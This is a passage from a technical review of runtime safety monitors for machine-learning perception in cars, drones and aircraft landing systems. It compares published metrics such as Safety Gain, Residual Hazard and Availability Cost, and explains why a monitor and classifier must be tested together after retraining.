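Guerin and colleagues tested their measures on a classifier, a simulated car and a drone. In each case, they scored the same monitors under two sets of assumptions.

The classifier was a small CIFAR-10 network with 79% accuracy, tested on ordinary photographs and copies with changed brightness. Both monitors learned what is typical of each class and rejected unusual images. One used the classifier's activations, and the other used those of an autoencoder trained on the same photographs. Each monitor's threshold was set to reject 30% of the training images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

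| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder activations | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier activations | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The monitor that used the classifier's activations rejected right and wrong labels at the same rate, so it did no better than chance. The autoencoder monitor did somewhat better. Guerin and colleagues say the autoencoder monitor's higher Availability Cost makes sense because it has no information about the classifier's predictions, but it also rejected more than twice as many images in total as the activation monitor. When they scored the monitors on detecting changes in brightness instead of classifier errors, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain than the activation monitor.

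The second experiment used a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an object detector has to find the pedestrian in time for the car to brake. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if the detected objects change implausibly from one frame to the next. The test had 53 runs of 220 frames each, with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

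In the third experiment, a drone that has lost its position must choose a place to land. A network labels every pixel in a photograph of the ground, and the system looks for circular areas without roads or buildings. The monitor checks each candidate area again at higher resolution and rejects any in which it finds a forbidden pixel. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. Guerin and colleagues tested this on 420 images, made from 70 originals and five kinds of disturbance. They didn't compute an Availability Cost, because an emergency landing has no mission except safety.

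| Experiment | What the evaluator scores | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian | Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Each candidate area | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone | The place where the drone lands | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

The pedestrian monitor removes three quarters of the hazard when scored frame by frame, and it rarely rejects a correct detection. But 15% of the runs without the monitor ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of those accidents. It also cut availability by 80%.

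Availability drops sharply because each alarm in the simulation stops the car for the rest of the run, so an early false alarm ends the run with most of the trip undone. If false alarms occurred independently on 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 frames on average. A car that could start again would lose much less time. The simulated car also stops instantly, which makes the monitor look more effective at preventing accidents than it would be on a road. The accident figures are rough, because 15% of 53 runs is only about eight accidents.

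For the drone, the monitor removed 80% of the hazard when scored on candidate areas, but only about a third when scored on the final landing place. The results differ because rejecting a good area can be dangerous. If the monitor mistakenly rejects an empty field that the network correctly chose, and there is no other candidate, the drone comes down by parachute wherever it is, possibly on a road. This mistake has a negative Safety Gain when the landing place is scored, but it isn't counted in a score based on recall.

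The car uses object detection, which can be partly right, and the drone uses semantic segmentation, which classifies pixels instead of whole images. The results still apply to image classifiers, because a monitor for a classifier also accepts or rejects outputs and leaves the rest of the system to respond. A road sign classifier can have the same problem as the drone. If a car ignores every sign whose label the monitor rejects, rejecting a correct "stop" creates a hazard that didn't exist before. In the invented example, if 30 of the 108 correct labels that the monitor rejected were for stop signs, the Safety Gain would fall from 0.100 to 0.070 or less.

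*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, evaluates each monitor together with the action that follows an alarm. An alarm is useful only if that action can still succeed and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, given how often failures occur. Changing the recovery routine or deadline can therefore change whether an alarm is useful, even with the same monitor. The experiments cover only simulated robots and a single scripted recovery routine.

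### Three monitors in series on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues used the same measures for their runway detector. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, located it inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 uncorrupted test images.

Each image passed through three monitors in turn. The first compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the range specified for a landing approach. The second, described earlier, checked brightness and other simple image properties. It was adapted from work on air taxis in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). The third used activation boxes. The last column of the table follows from the other three columns.

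| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image check | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Activation boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Position check and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

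Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the network got wrong and 39% of those it got right. The error rate among accepted images was 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% for all images. The activation boxes alone achieved almost the same rate with about a fifth of the Availability Cost.

Adding the image check to the other two monitors raised the Safety Gain by 0.023 and the Availability Cost by 0.108. The check therefore discarded nearly five usable images for each extra failure it caught, and the error rate among accepted images didn't improve.

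The monitors' combined gains nearly match the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors are complementary. The match is weak evidence for this, because three monitors that caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the failures independently of one another would have a combined Safety Gain of 0.102, slightly more than the 0.097 observed, even if each chose its images at random.

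The Availability Cost of the position check should be interpreted differently, because that check rejects images taken outside the approach the system was designed for. The system should refuse those images even if the network is right. Among images taken within that approach, the other two monitors rejected 33% of the failures and 24% of the correct detections.

#### Blurred, bright and foggy images

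Dario and colleagues also applied five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. They left the position data unchanged, so the position check could not detect the corruption. The table gives some results for the image check and activation boxes together. The last two columns are again calculated from the published scores.

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Images accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
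|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 0.033 | 0.589 | 16% | 20% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 0.009 | 0.672 | 4% | 20% |
| Defocus blur, severe | 61.6% | 0 | 0.384 | 0% | – |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 0.275 | 0.214 | 67% | 41% |

The monitors achieved a Residual Hazard of zero for severe defocus blur only by rejecting every image. In severe fog, they rejected 96% of the images, although the network was right on 71%. Nearly all of these rejections came from the image check.

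Frosted blur, by contrast, barely changes the properties that the image check measures, so the monitors accepted two thirds of the images. The monitors had a Safety Gain of 0.112, but picking the rejected images at random would have worked at least as well, because the accepted images had a slightly higher error rate than the full set.

Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates for corrupted images because such conditions are rare. For fog, they have a better reason, which is that their specification excludes it. They still conclude that availability is too low for a safety-critical system. A landing system that rejects 41% of ordinary images would need another reliable way to find the runway, or would have to combine several images before acting.

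### Why the monitor and classifier need a joint test

A developer can calculate how many errors get past the monitor from the classifier's error rate and the monitor's recall on that classifier's own errors. If the classifier is wrong on 16% of images and the monitor catches 65% of those errors, then 16% × 35% = 5.6% of predictions are errors that get through. Testing the two components separately might save work, but the calculation can fail if the 65% is an average over test conditions or comes from tests with another classifier.

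Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed this problem for any program paired with a checker. Let d(x) be the probability that the program fails on input x, and c(x) the probability that the checker catches a failure on x. Then

probability of an undetected failure = average d × (1 − average c) − covariance of d and c

If the checker is weakest on the inputs where the program fails most, the covariance is negative and more failures get through than the simple product predicts.

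For example, suppose half of the images show clear weather and half show fog. The classifier is wrong on 2% of the clear images and 30% of the foggy ones, and the monitor catches 90% of the errors in clear weather and 40% in fog. The average error rate is again 16% and the average detection rate 65%, so multiplying 16% by the 35% missed gives 5.6% of predictions as undetected errors. The actual figure is half of (2% × 10% + 30% × 60%), or 9.1%. The monitor catches only 43% of all errors because most of them happen in fog, where it misses more.

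Monitors that use the classifier's activations are especially prone to this kind of overlap. Popov and Strigini show that using separate data or a simpler design doesn't guarantee avoiding it. The share of failures a checker catches depends on which failures the program produces, so a recall measured on one classifier may be wrong for another, even if both have the same accuracy.

#### Retraining can make the combination less safe

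Fixing a fault in the program can make the whole system worse. Popov and Strigini describe a repair that removes a fault the checker used to catch but introduces another that it misses. A change is certain to be harmless only if it corrects the program's output for some inputs without making it wrong for any others, and retraining a neural network rarely guarantees this.

The same can happen to the classifier in the invented example, which makes 160 errors, 60 of which the monitor misses. Retraining might cut the errors to 100, mostly by fixing uncertain predictions that the monitor used to catch, and leave the monitor catching only 30. Accuracy would rise from 84% to 90%, but Residual Hazard would also rise, from 0.060 to 0.070. Safety Gain would fall from 0.100 to 0.030, but a fall in Safety Gain is not always bad, because a better classifier leaves fewer errors to catch. Residual Hazard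 is therefore the more reliable measure for comparing the system before and after retraining.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a monitor without machine learning used laser measurements to brake before a collision. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed each crash that had happened without the monitor, with emergency braking switched on for the last two seconds. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

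| Traffic | Measure | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal | Crashes that the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Normal | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
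| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor could handle, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as before would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39% across four levels of traffic.

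These cars were far from ready for the road, since even the best version crashed about once every three and a half kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues say that their results prove the effect exists but do not show how common it is. The replay method also cannot capture accidents that the monitor causes, for instance by braking so hard that another car hits the vehicle from behind. More training was not always harmful, as the fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first at every level of traffic.

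They conclude that developers need to retest the complete system after every change to the learned component. That is expensive for a vehicle, but a first check of an image classifier takes little work, because the developer only has to run the new classifier and the monitor on the same labelled images and count the errors that the monitor misses. If the monitor is refitted, this check should come afterwards.

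### What aviation and road-vehicle guidance asks for

The central concepts for machine learning at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) include the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system may operate, and "learning assurance", a structured process for showing that a learned component is fit for its purpose. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA also recommends that training data represent the specified domain and stresses the need to monitor for OOD inputs. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, treats OOD detection as part of the safety assessment and discusses runtime monitoring for a system that detects other aircraft.

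In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal was open for comment for three months and that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the agency's framework sets high-level objectives but offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned component. Developers still have to work out many of those details, which for a monitor would include how much Residual Hazard and Availability Cost the aircraft can tolerate.

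The standard ISO 34503 describes how to specify a road vehicle's operational design domain. Salvi and colleagues report that the standard's default mode requires a monitor that detects when the vehicle leaves this domain. Such a monitor would detect that a car approved only for daylight is driving at night, but not that it misread a stop sign at noon. Slides from a February 2024 workshop of IFIP (2024), an international federation for information processing, discuss ISO PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles. The questions they list include which safety metrics to measure and what values to accept.

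A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, can connect a perception error rate to an accident rate. Salvi and colleagues built one for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. They multiplied a miss rate of 0.23 per frame by the probability of encountering a stopped car in a given frame, 0.0022, and assumed that every miss causes a crash. The result is about 0.0005 crashes per frame, or about one every three minutes at ten frames per second. This is far too pessimistic because, by their own description of the system, a crash requires 14 missed frames in a row. A usable estimate would need the probability of such a run of misses, both with and without the monitor. Raising the single-frame miss rate to the 14th power would not give that probability, because consecutive frames are not independent.
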